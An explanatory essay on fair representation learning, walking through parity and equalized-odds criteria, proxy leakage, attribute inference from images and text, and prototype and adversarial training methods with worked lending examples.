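# What fair representation learning found about leakage, proxies and impossibility, and what carries over to limiting AI knowledge

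## Protected attributes, representations and the aim of removing one from the other

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to turn records about people into a form that still supports useful predictions but no longer reveals a chosen characteristic, such as race or sex. Researchers worry that programs used to decide on loans, jobs, university places and bail will tend to repeat whatever discrimination went into the past decisions they learn from. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) proposed changing the data before anyone trains a decision-making program on it. Most later work starts from that paper. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) judged that the field's basic concepts, objectives and ways of testing had not changed in the decade since.

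### A lender's records

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers. Each record, X, includes details such as income, debts, employment and postcode. The lender has also recorded whether each borrower repaid. Repayment is the task label, Y, which the lender wants to predict for new applicants.

The protected attribute, S, is a property of a person that the decision should not depend on. Here it is race, simplified to two groups, A and B, with 500 people in each. Which properties deserve protection is a question for law and politics. *Classification*, a textbook chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, lists race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth among those protected in the United States.

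In group A, 400 of the 500 borrowers repaid their loans, and in group B, 300 of the 500 did. These shares, 80% and 60%, are the groups' base rates. The difference might reflect lower wages in group B, worse loan terms or something else, but the arithmetic below does not depend on the cause. The difference itself matters. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, observes that discussions about fairness often arise where base rates differ.

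An encoder is the part of a model that turns a record X into a representation Z, which is a list of numbers. A classifier then uses Z to decide whether to approve or refuse. Real representations can contain hundreds of numbers, but the one in this example will mostly have a single entry, either "high" or "low", so that the sums can be checked by hand. If we only deleted the race column, race could often still be inferred from postcode and the other columns, so the encoder has to change those too.

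### Two tests of a fair decision

Demographic parity requires each group to receive positive decisions at the same rate. The usual measure of failure is the gap between the two approval rates. If the lender approves 350 people from each group, both rates are 70% and the gap is zero. If the lender approves exactly the 700 people who will repay, the rates are 80% and 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points.

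A lender with perfect foresight therefore fails the test, which is one of two standard complaints that Kilbertus reports. The other is that a lender acting in bad faith can pass it too easily. The lender could carefully choose which 350 people to approve in group A and then, in group B, approve all 200 people who will default plus 150 others. These approvals would satisfy parity, but group B's repayment record would soon look terrible. Zemel and colleagues described the same trick in hiring, where an employer interviews unqualified members of a group, expecting them to fail.

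A gap between groups can be hard to interpret, and demographic parity takes no account of the reasons for it. For example, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men. A 1975 analysis traced this to women applying to more competitive departments, and found that within each department they did slightly better than men. Kilbertus, who retells the case, adds that some departments may have discouraged women from applying.

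Equalized odds, which Hardt and two colleagues proposed in 2016, uses the task label, unlike demographic parity. It requires each group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. For the lender, a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults, and a false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. Suppose that in both groups the lender wrongly refuses 10% of the good payers and wrongly approves 20% of the defaulters, so equalized odds holds. The lender then approves 380 applicants in group A (360 good payers and 20 defaulters) and 310 in group B (270 and 40). The approval rates are 76% and 62%, so demographic parity fails by 14 percentage points.

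Better tuning would not reconcile the two. With these base rates and equal error rates in both groups, the gap in approvals is always 0.2 times the difference between the approval rates for good payers and defaulters, which here is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.14. The gap is zero only when the lender approves defaulters at the same rate as good payers, which makes its decisions unrelated to repayment.

A lender who predicts repayment perfectly satisfies equalized odds, but the criterion depends heavily on the labels, Y. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017), drawing on earlier work, notes that a test that ignores the labels may be more suitable if they come from biased past decisions. The labels are also incomplete, because nobody can see whether a person who was refused a loan would have paid it back, as *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova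 and Roth, 2018) points out.

### Why independence would carry over to every later decision

Both tests apply to decisions. To say how much a representation gives away, the field uses mutual information, written I(Z;S), which measures how far knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S:

I(Z;S) = Σ p(z,s) · log₂ [ p(z,s) / (p(z) · p(s)) ]

The sum is over every pair of values of Z and S. If Z and S are independent, p(z,s) equals p(z) times p(s), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero.

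Someone guessing the race of a random borrower from the 1,000 starts with one bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss. If the encoder marks everyone in group A "high" and everyone in group B "low", the mark reveals race exactly, and I(Z;S) is 1 bit. If it instead marks 400 people in A and 100 in B "high", guessing A for "high" and B for "low" is right 80% of the time. About 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so I(Z;S) is about 0.28 bits. If it marks 350 people in each group "high", the mark doesn't help in guessing race, and I(Z;S) is zero.

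In this last representation, the encoder can choose the 350 people in each group by taking good payers first. It then marks as "high" 350 of the 400 good payers in group A, and all 300 good payers plus 50 others in group B. We call this the clean code. A lender who receives only the clean code can approve everyone marked "high", which is 70% of each group, or everyone marked "low", which is 30% of each. Tossing a coin for each person marked "high" approves about 35% of each group. Any rule the lender uses has the same expected approval rate in both groups, because Z has the same distribution in both.

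The general form of this result is the data processing inequality from information theory, which holds that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If a decision Ŷ depends on race S only through Z, then I(Ŷ;S) ≤ I(Z;S), so when Z carries no information about race, neither does Ŷ. This is true for any such decision rule, including random rules and classifiers not yet invented. The bound no longer applies if a lender combines Z with another file on the same people, because the decision then depends on more than Z.

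McNamara and colleagues proved an exact limit on how far decisions can depart from demographic parity when a representation Z still carries a little information about S. The proof uses the fact that any decision that favours one group can also serve as a guess at who belongs to it. In the earlier example, the representation marks 400 people in A and 100 in B as "high". A lender who approves everyone marked "high" approves 80% of A and 20% of B, a gap of 60 points. If approval is treated as a guess that the person is in A, that guess is wrong for 20% of A and 20% of B. Its average error over the two groups is 0.2, and 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, which equals the gap. The same algebra works for every rule, so the largest gap anyone can produce from Z is one minus twice the error of the best possible guesser of S. That gap is zero when the best guesser does no better than a coin flip.

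All of this concerns demographic parity. A code Z that is independent of S can still violate equalized odds, as the clean code does. A lender who approves the people marked "high" lends to 50 of group B's 200 defaulters and none of group A's, and refuses 50 good payers in group A and none in group B. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) proved a matching limit for equalized odds, but it requires the guesser of S to receive the label Y as well as Z.

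### The promise of a reusable clean representation

Zemel and colleagues proposed dividing the work between two parties. An impartial party, which may see the protected attribute, converts the records once. (Their own method gave each person a probability of belonging to each of a handful of typical profiles.) A vendor who wants to make predictions then receives only the converted records. According to the paper, using these records as input is enough to "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

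The two-party scheme came from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, which had two practical drawbacks. Someone had to supply, in advance, a measure of how similar any two people are, and the conversion covered only a fixed set of people, with no procedure for new applicants. Zemel and colleagues instead learned both the measure and the conversion from data.

McNamara and colleagues assign roles in a lending example. A credit bureau is the data producer and cleans the records. A bank is the data user, which they treat as untrusted because its incentive is to predict repayment well, and that may make its decisions less fair. A government authority checks the bureau's guarantees. The bureau doesn't need to know who repaid, which helps because loan histories usually belong to the bank.

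More recent versions of the promise are more exact. In *FARE* (2022), the data producer issues a certificate stating a limit that the parity gap of any classifier trained on the representation should not exceed. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the producer choose the limit. For example, the producer can ask for a gap of at most 5 points, with 95% confidence, for every later task and classifier, including a classifier designed to discriminate. If the data cannot support that guarantee, the procedure returns "No Solution Found". The guarantee assumes that the producer has tested Z against the best possible guesser of S, though in practice the producer uses the best guesser it can train. It also assumes that future applicants resemble past ones.

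Most research since has examined how much of this holds when real users work with the data. Chouldechova and Roth wrote that others may "in principle" use the cleaned data without risk of disparate outcomes, but immediately warned that a user with a more powerful model than the producer's might recover the attribute. Lechner and Ben-David (2022) proved in *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations* that the promise, in its general form, cannot hold.

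### Fair decisions and safe data are different goals

Papers in the field often had two aims, which Cerrato and colleagues call fair allocation and invariant representations, but tested only one. Fair allocation means that one particular classifier, the one its developer builds on Z, makes fair decisions about loans or interviews. An invariant representation is independent of S, so that a trusted party can share it with strangers.

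Allocation can easily be fair even when the representation reveals the protected attribute. If we attach a second number that records race to the clean code, a classifier that ignores that number has a parity gap of zero, but anyone who receives the file can read every borrower's race.

Real methods also fail this way, though less blatantly. Cerrato and colleagues trained eight of them on six datasets, then used automated model-search software to try to recover the protected attribute from the representations. Several methods that allocated fairly still left the attribute in their representations. One explanation they offer is that when S and Y are correlated, a classifier that is simply bad at predicting Y will also look fairly even-handed.

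This distinction affects whether fair representation learning is worth doing. Simpler techniques exist for fair allocation alone, and where the decision-maker may use S openly, adjusting a classifier's outputs afterwards is provably optimal. Cerrato and colleagues conclude that safe distribution is the only advantage unique to fair representations. *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimization (passing on no more data than a task needs), likewise treats fair representation learning as a way to limit what any recipient can infer. Developers of new methods still test them mainly by training ordinary classifiers on the cleaned data. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this with three standard classifiers on income records from Alabama, and includes Zemel's method among its baselines.

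### Three kinds of data user

Whether a representation is safe to hand over depends on who receives it. Madras and colleagues distinguished an adversarial vendor, who tries to discriminate, from an indifferent one, who cares only about accurate predictions. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, added a user who actively wants to be fair, and spelled out what each requires of Z:

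- Against a malicious user, every classifier that anyone could build on Z must be fair.
- For an accuracy-driven user, only the most accurate classifiers on Z must be fair, since those are the ones this user will look for.
- For a fairness-driven user, it is enough that some classifier on Z is both fair and reasonably accurate.

Three hypothetical versions of the lender's records show how much these can differ. The first holds a perfect forecast of repayment together with race, the second holds only the forecast, and the third holds the clean code. The table gives the parity gap that each kind of lender would produce and, for the fairness-driven lender, the highest share of correct decisions possible with a gap of zero.

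| File | Malicious lender | Accuracy-driven lender | Fairness-driven lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and race | 100 points | 20 points | 0 points, 90% correct |
| Forecast alone | 20 points | 20 points | 0 points, 70% correct |
| Clean code | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points, 90% correct |

With race in the file, the malicious lender approves all of A and none of B. The fairness-driven lender uses the same column to equalize the approval rates, which results in 100 wrong decisions in 1,000. Without that column, the malicious lender can do much less damage, but the fairness-driven lender can reach parity only by ignoring the forecast, for instance by approving everybody, which is right 70% of the time. Lechner and colleagues proved more generally that an extra feature never makes a malicious or fairness-driven user's goal harder to reach. For an accuracy-driven user, an extra feature can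 raise or lower unfairness, depending on what else is in the file.

The bottom row shows the result the field hopes for, and the example's assumptions made it easier to achieve. The data producer had a perfect forecast, knew everyone's race, and had to satisfy demographic parity for only one task in one fixed population.

Language models raise the same questions because one party prepares them and many others build on them. Luo and colleagues, for example, list GPT-4 among the general representations that people use as a base for text classification. A developer may want a model to lack specific knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more contagious, while remaining good at the rest of biology. A model that does not give the answer when asked is comparable to a classifier that decides fairly. Whether the knowledge is out of reach is a separate question, and it depends on whether the person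 who has the model only wants help with ordinary biology or is willing to retrain it to get the answer.

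## Why deleting an attribute leaves proxies for it

The simplest way to keep a lender from using race is to delete the race column before training a model. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, and most of them consider it inadequate because the other columns usually contain proxies, which are features or combinations of features that predict the deleted attribute. Some proxies are easy to spot, such as names, which Kilbertus notes are rarely treated as protected attributes but often indicate gender or ethnicity. Deleting the obvious proxies as well helps less than one might expect, since many weak predictors together can be as informative as a strong one.

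### How weak clues add up

Suppose a lender's file contains yes-or-no features, such as whether a customer rents, owns a car or shops at a particular chain. Each feature is true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the groups are the same size. Someone who looks at just one feature and guesses A if it is true and B if it is false will be right 60% of the time.

With three features, the guesser can take a majority vote. For a member of A, all three features point to A with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The vote is therefore right 64.8% of the time, and the sums for group B come out the same. For any odd number n of features, the probability is

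P(correct) = Σ C(n,k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The formula assumes that the features are independent within each group, so that once we know a customer's group, learning one feature doesn't help us predict another.

| Independent features | Correct guesses | Possible gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
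| 1 | 60% | 20 points |
| 3 | 65% | 30 points |
| 11 | 75% | 51 points |
| 25 | 85% | 69 points |
| 101 | 98% | 96 points |

The last column shows the largest gap in approval rates that a lender could create between the two groups by approving exactly the customers whom the vote places in A. It is calculated from the limit that McNamara and colleagues proved, which is one minus twice the guesser's error. Accuracy rises with the number of features, n, because the average number of features pointing to A differs between the groups by 0.2n, while the random variation in that number grows only with the square root of n.

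In practice, the features are unlikely to be independent. Someone who rents probably also lives in a flat and has no garden, so those three columns may provide little more information than one. If all 101 features were copies of each other, the vote would be right 60% of the time, the same as a single feature. If every pair of features has a correlation of ρ within each group, n features are equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 101 features are equivalent to about nine, and the vote is right about 73% of the time. Adding more features with the same correlation never raises the equivalent number above ten.

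But correlations between features can also reveal a person's group. Suppose that in each of two racial groups, A and B, half the people rent and half own a car. In A all the renters own cars, and in B none of them do. Neither feature alone helps predict the group, but together they identify it every time. A developer who checks the columns one by one and deletes those that correlate with race would keep both.

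### Redlining and redundant encoding

Computer scientists described the problem before fair representation learning existed. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied decision rules extracted from credit records and showed that removing all the discriminatory attributes is not enough to prevent discrimination when other background knowledge is available. They illustrate this with invented figures in the longer version, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*. A bank's records do not mention race, but 95% of people from one New York neighbourhood are in the bad credit class, compared with 25% across the city. Census data show that 80% of the neighbourhood is Black. Only five of every 100 residents avoid the bad rating, so even if all five are Black, 75 of the 80 Black residents, or about 94%, receive it.

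This is redlining, the practice of denying services to whole neighbourhoods, usually because the residents are poor or not white. An auditor can use the census figures to detect it in a file without a race column, but a bank could use them just as well to discriminate.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls the general problem redundant encoding, in which a decision-maker replaces an explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice. Online advertisers, for example, may hold years of someone's browsing history, and the paper suggests that group membership could be "embedded holographically in the history". Similarly, deleting the fields for sex and "interested in" from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, since an earlier, somewhat informal study had predicted men's sexual orientation from that of their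 male friends. Such an encoding can affect decisions even if nobody knows it exists. This argument soon became standard. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which introduced equalized odds, uses it to dismiss unawareness, the approach of ignoring the protected attribute, in a single sentence.

Dwork and colleagues also noticed that hiding one attribute can leave a narrower one exposed. Suppose an advertiser shows an advertisement to 20% of people with HIV and 20% of everyone else. Whether someone sees the advertisement then reveals nothing about their HIV status. But if every HIV-positive person who sees it has AIDS, the advertiser has still targeted people with AIDS.

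### Testing for proxies by trying to predict the attribute

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) had earlier based a test on the link between guessing race and unequal approval rates. An auditor removes the race column from the file, trains a classifier to predict race from the remaining columns, and measures how often it is wrong. The auditor doesn't need to see the lender's model or know the lender's intentions.

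The test relates to disparate impact, a concept in US law that applies when a process looks neutral but produces widely different outcomes for different groups. Employment regulators use a rule of thumb called the 80% rule. As Feldman and colleagues formalized it, a process fails if the minority's selection rate is 80% or less of the majority's. A process that fails is not automatically illegal, because an employer can argue business necessity.

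A lender who approves 75% of group A and 60% of group B is exactly at this limit. Read as guesses at who belongs to A, these approvals have an average error over the two groups of 42.5%, which Feldman and colleagues call the balanced error rate. In general, if a lender approves a share β of group B and fails the 80% rule, it must approve at least 1.25β of group A. Its decisions then predict group membership with a balanced error of at most

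(1 − 1.25β + β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8.

So if the best possible guesser has a balanced error above 42.5%, every rule that approves 60% of group B will pass.

The certificate is useless when β is small. A lender who approves 1% of A and nobody in B fails the 80% rule as badly as possible, but these decisions predict group membership barely better than chance, with a balanced error of 49.5%. Feldman and colleagues acknowledged this, and *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that a high balanced error does not by itself rule out disparate impact.

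In practice, nobody has the best possible guesser. Feldman and colleagues ran their test on credit, income and firefighter promotion records with simple classifiers, and the certified datasets satisfied the 80% rule apart from a few cases very close to the threshold. They noted that a better classifier makes a more sensitive detector. An unchanged file that passed in 2014 might therefore fail today. Their repair method also adjusts each column separately, so it would leave the proxy made of renting and car ownership untouched.

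### Traces that no single feature explains

Medical images are the best-known case of a proxy that people could not see. Radiologists widely assumed that race was almost impossible to identify from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race, mainly using three chest X-ray collections with about 680,000 images from 209,000 patients. They tested the classifiers on other patients, including some from different hospitals.

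They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a random patient of a certain race a higher score for that race than it gives a random patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from a collection not used in training, 0.87 to 0.90 on chest CT scans from other collections, and 0.81 on mammograms.

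The researchers then looked for an explanation. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density alone 0.54, and diagnoses at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build combined reached only 0.65. The classifiers still worked on patients with no recorded disease and on images from which the team had clipped the brightest areas, such as bone. They did almost as well on most patches covering one ninth of an image as on the whole image. Some filtered images remained informative even when the team's radiologists could no longer recognize them as X-rays. Balancing the training data by disease, however, lowered the AUC to 0.75.

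Gichoya and colleagues concluded that none of the proxies they tested could account for the result, but said a combination of many features might explain part of it. The arithmetic above shows why this is hard to rule out. They also warned that it might be impossible to make a medical model "colorblind" by removing the features that encode race. Their experiments establish that the images contain information about race, but not that a classifier trained to diagnose pneumonia uses it. The study also did not measure any new disparities in care.

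The result does not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes similar tests on ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted age and sex well, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were weaker and did not transfer. The race predictions seemed to rely on known differences between the patient populations. Proxies of that kind could disappear at another hospital.

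In all these experiments, researchers trained a classifier to predict the attribute. In *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026) asked whether a withheld attribute can shape a representation that nobody trained to find it. They used self-organizing maps, an older technique in which each point on a grid holds a prototype record. The algorithm repeatedly takes a real record, finds the most similar prototype, and makes that prototype and its neighbours on the grid slightly more like the record. Similar people gradually end up near each other on the grid.

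One dataset consisted of answers to 22 questions about ethics and morals from the World Values Survey in five countries, without the respondents' ages. The other contained 27,024 US census records. From these the team had removed the attribute they wanted to recover, along with every column whose correlation with it exceeded 0.3. The strongest remaining correlation with age was 0.27. (The 60/40 features in the lender's file have a correlation of 0.2 with group membership.)

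The team then tested whether the distance between a person and the map's nearest prototype ranked people by age. They used Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical. The correlation with age was between 0.52 and 0.85 in the five countries. In the census data, it was 0.83 for age, 0.69 for income and 0.43 for capital gains. Five other common ways of compressing data never produced a correlation above 0.44, even when the team searched their outputs for the linear combination that best matched the attribute.

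The map for Canada has about 194,000 prototypes for 4,018 people, so the 0.85 reflects how the method arranged those particular people, and a fresh sample might give a different result. The other methods scored low, but their representations may not be safe, because a more flexible classifier might find what a linear search missed. Still, the study shows that deleting an attribute and its strongest proxies can leave enough information for an ordinary data-exploration tool to sort people by that attribute.

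### Language models as guessers

Researchers have been predicting writers' age and gender from their text for well over a decade. This used to require a labelled collection of texts and a purpose-built classifier, but a general language model can now do it. *SPARC* (2026), which extends this work to transcribed speech, credits a 2024 study by Staab and others with recasting such predictions as a privacy risk. That study used 520 real Reddit profiles and eight attributes, and found that language models could infer personal information without having memorized anything about the writers.

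The clues are often innocuous. A test set in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) includes the remark that "even vending machines are built into apartment walls here", which points to Tokyo. Another writer is evidently in a relationship, because they mention missed anniversaries and shared calendars. Removing names and addresses would leave both clues in place. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), people who try to clean up their own messages before sending them to a chatbot tend to do it inadequately because the work is tedious.

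While a language model reads, it keeps a running internal state, which is a very long list of numbers. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports an experiment with 300 authors in which an attacker saw none of the text and received only 8,192 of these numbers, or 0.174% of the state of a Qwen model. The attacker estimated age to within five years for 47.7% of authors, compared with 24.0% for always guessing the median age. The average error fell from 11.3 years to 6.6, and the attacker also beat the baselines for sex, relationship status and education. However, the comments came from SynthPAI, a collection that language models wrote while playing invented people, and a model playing a 60-year-old may sound closer to the stereotype than real 60-year-olds do.

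*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested this weakness using writing by people of known age whose style ran against the stereotype. Six frontier models misjudged the writers' ages, and their confidence was poorly calibrated. Formality often does correlate with age, so a guesser that relies on it will be right about many people but wrong about a teenager who writes formally.

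Stronger models can, to a considerable extent, turn weak traces of an attribute into usable proxies. The data limit how well any model can predict the attribute, but earlier methods may have fallen far short of that limit. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) describes how current models can combine weak signals scattered across a text, as the majority vote does in the lender's file. These models also make it easy to try this on millions of people. A developer who judges a file safe because today's tools cannot recover race from it is therefore partly assuming that future tools won't be able to either. Active removal has the same problem when a stronger classifier arrives later, and attempts to withhold knowledge from a language model may have it too if the model can rebuild that knowledge from related material.

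### When a blind model relies on proxies

Developers sometimes use race or sex during training to equalize approval rates, but withhold it from the finished model to keep the model formally blind to it. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) argued that this can harm people in the group it is supposed to help.

Researchers created an artificial hiring dataset in which the employer had considered only work experience. Men averaged 11 years and women five, so the employer hired far more men. The data also included hair length, which differed between the sexes but had not affected hiring. The researchers then trained a classifier that was not given applicants' sex to hire men and women at nearly equal rates. It gave weight to hair length because that was the available clue to sex. As a result, it favored some long-haired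 men and rejected some short-haired women whom an ordinary classifier would have hired on their experience.

This happens because hair length reveals sex only partially. If the remaining features x reveal the protected attribute s completely, some function g can compute s from x. Any rule f(x, s) that uses s openly then has a nominally blind copy, f(x, g(x)), that makes the same decisions. Lipton and colleagues thought the copy should be no less legally suspect than the original. They also observed that the approach gives developers a reason to collect more proxies, because features that predict sex make it easier to equalize the rates, even if they don't help predict job performance.

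Their alternative is to use the attribute openly and set a separate cut-off for each group. This keeps candidates within a group in order of their predicted success, so no woman is rejected because of her hair. They proved that a blind rule can never be more accurate than this one at the same approval rates for each group. Developers turned to blind models because it is disputed whether the law permits separate cut-offs. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) goes further, warning that rewarding irrelevant proxies could amplify the injustices that blind models are meant to reduce.

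An encoder that never sees race when it converts a record may have a similar effect. It has to determine what to change from the other columns, so it may treat a person who is atypical of their group as a member of the other group.

### Proxies that are also relevant

Hair length is easy to delete because it has nothing to do with the job. Work experience, also a fairly strong proxy for sex in the same dataset, is harder to delete because it is the only column that mattered to hiring. Income poses a similar problem for the lender. If we delete everything that helps to predict race, we may delete most of what helps to predict repayment.

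In Griggs v. Duke Power Co., which Feldman and colleagues discuss, the Supreme Court stopped a company from using intelligence tests and high school diplomas that correlated with race, even though the company had not considered race explicitly. But US courts do not treat correlation as decisive, and another employer might be able to defend a similarly correlated requirement by showing that the job demands it. People can also disagree about whether Berkeley should have corrected for applicants' choice of department.

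More data of the same kind might not settle such disagreements. Kilbertus constructs two causal accounts that produce the same statistics but should be judged differently on fairness. An auditor who measures only how well a column predicts race, sex or repayment cannot tell them apart. Before removing a proxy, a developer has to decide how the correlation arose and whether the decision may depend on it.

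## How a model is trained to hide an attribute

A developer who has decided that a representation should not reveal race can build that aim into training. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, to reduce a loss, which is a measure of error. Most methods for hiding an attribute add a second loss to the usual one:

total loss = task loss + λ · attribute loss

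The task loss measures how badly the representation Z serves its purpose, such as predicting repayment. The attribute loss measures how much Z reveals about S, and the weight λ sets how much this loss counts relative to the task loss. Cerrato and colleagues write the sum as (1 − γ) · task loss + γ · attribute loss, so their γ = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate the attribute loss.

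The lender's 1,000 records illustrate the effect of the weight λ. Here the task loss is the share of wrong decisions, and the attribute loss is the parity gap. A perfect forecast of repayment makes no mistakes but has a gap of 0.2, so its total loss is 0.2λ. The clean code, which marks 350 people in each group "high", leads to 10% wrong decisions and no gap, so its total loss is 0.1. Training should therefore produce the forecast if λ is below 0.5 and the clean code if it is above. If λ is zero, the developer gets an ordinary model. If λ is very large, the task hardly matters, and a representation that is identical for everyone scores almost as well as any other.

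The two losses come in different units, so a weight of 25 in one method may have less effect than a weight of 1 in another. Developers usually train many models with different weights and choose among them using held-out data.

### Prototypes

The method of Zemel and colleagues needs records, task labels and group membership. It places a small number of prototypes, or typical profiles, among the records and assigns each person to every prototype with some probability. For a person x and prototype v_k, this is

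P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j)),

where d measures distance. With two prototypes, a borrower at distance 1 from one and distance 2 from the other gets probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

Training moves the prototypes to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

- The reconstruction loss compares each record with an average of the prototypes, weighted by that person's probabilities.
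- The prediction loss compares each label with a similar average of scores. If the two prototypes have repayment scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the borrower's prediction is about 0.77.
- The parity loss takes the average probability of each prototype in group A, subtracts the average in group B, and adds up the absolute differences.

When the parity loss is zero, the average prediction is the same in both groups, because each prediction is a weighted sum of the probabilities. Zemel and colleagues also let the distance function weight features differently in each group. For example, economics grades might predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sports might predict it in another. With group-specific weights, the encoder needs each new person's group as an input.

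*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) criticizes the parity loss for comparing only averages. Suppose half of group A maps to the first prototype with probability 1 and the other half with probability 0, while everyone in group B maps to it with probability 0.5. The averages match, so the parity loss is zero, but the probabilities reveal everyone's group.

This leak would disappear if the data producer used these probabilities to draw one prototype at random for each person and released only the result. But when Zemel and colleagues reused their representation for a second task, they passed on the probabilities. They also reported that, in the Adult dataset of US census records, the average probability of any prototype differed by at most 0.0027 between men and women. That limits how much a random draw would reveal about a person's sex, but not how much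 the probabilities reveal.

### Training against an adversary

Another way to calculate the attribute loss is to train a second model to guess the attribute and measure how well it does. Jürgen Schmidhuber trained representations against a predictor in 1991, and Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied the idea to fairness. They used four neural networks. An encoder turns X into Z, a predictor estimates Y from Z, a decoder tries to rebuild X from Z, and a training adversary guesses S from Z. The combined loss is

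α · reconstruction error + γ · prediction error − β · adversary's error.

Training sets the adversary's parameters to maximize this quantity, which means guessing S well, and the other three networks' parameters to minimize it, so this is a minimax problem. If only the last term counted, the encoder could solve the problem by giving everyone the same representation, so the other two terms have to keep Z useful.

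Ideally, Edwards and Storkey would have retrained the adversary to its best performance after every change to the encoder, but this would have taken far too long. They instead alternated, updating the adversary on one small batch of records and the other networks on the next. This process isn't guaranteed to settle down. If the adversary is too good, the encoder gets only weak gradients, the signals used to update it, and if the adversary is too poor, the gradients are uninformative. Edwards and Storkey sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary's training when its accuracy was above 90% and pausing the encoder's training when the adversary's accuracy was below 60%.

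On the Adult data, the gap between men and women fell roughly in a straight line as the weight on hiding sex increased relative to the weight on predicting income. Beyond a certain point, more weight made little difference.

The same approach works on images, where a handful of prototypes would fail. Edwards and Storkey added text to half of their training photographs of faces and trained an adversary to detect it. The network trained against this adversary learned to replace the text with plausible skin and hair, even though it never saw the same training photograph both with and without text.

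### One step of gradient reversal

A simpler way to run this contest came from research on making a classifier trained on one kind of data, such as film reviews, work on another, such as book reviews. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* introduced the method in 2014, and Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues developed it further in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). They wanted to remove information about which collection an input came from, but the method works equally well with race or sex.

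The gradient of a loss says how quickly the loss rises as a parameter increases. Ordinary training moves each parameter a small step in the opposite direction. With an adversary, one step goes as follows:

1. The encoder converts a batch of records into representations.
2. The classifier predicts Y and the adversary predicts S from the same representations.
3. The classifier and the adversary each change their own parameters to reduce their own loss.
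4. The encoder receives gradients from both, but with the sign of the adversary's gradient reversed.

For an encoder parameter θ and step size μ, the last update is

θ ← θ − μ · (∂L_task/∂θ − λ · ∂L_adversary/∂θ).

Suppose θ controls how strongly income affects Z. Income helps predict both repayment and race, so increasing θ reduces both losses. Let the gradients be −0.5 for the task and −0.8 for the adversary, with a step size of 0.1. With λ = 0, θ rises by 0.05. With λ = 0.5 it rises by 0.01, and with λ = 1 it falls by 0.03. If a column helps predict race but not repayment, any positive λ reduces its influence.

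Developers implement this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes Z forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass, or by −λ in the version from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). It has no trainable parameters and can be added to almost any neural network using standard software. After training, developers discard the adversary and keep the encoder.

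If the encoder makes the adversary's loss as large as possible, the adversary may end up confidently wrong about everyone, and anyone who reverses its guesses can then recover race from Z. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) describes an alternative in which the encoder pushes the adversary towards giving every possible answer the same probability.

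### Matching the adversary's loss to a fairness criterion

Edwards and Storkey used a standard loss averaged over all records, so a small group has little influence on it. Madras and colleagues showed the problem with an artificial example. Suppose there are 950 people in group A and 50 in group B, and Z marks 30 people in A and 20 in B. A lender who approves only the marked people approves 3.2% of A and 40% of B, a gap of 36.8 points. But most people are in A, even among those marked, so an adversary trained to be right as often as possible will guess A for everyone, and its guesses will show no gap.

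The standard loss partly captures this, because it also depends on the adversary's confidence. But knowing the mark reduces uncertainty about group membership by only about 0.05 bits, so removing it improves the encoder's loss only slightly.

Madras and colleagues instead averaged the adversary's error within each group. For demographic parity, their attribute loss is

1 − (average error in A + average error in B).

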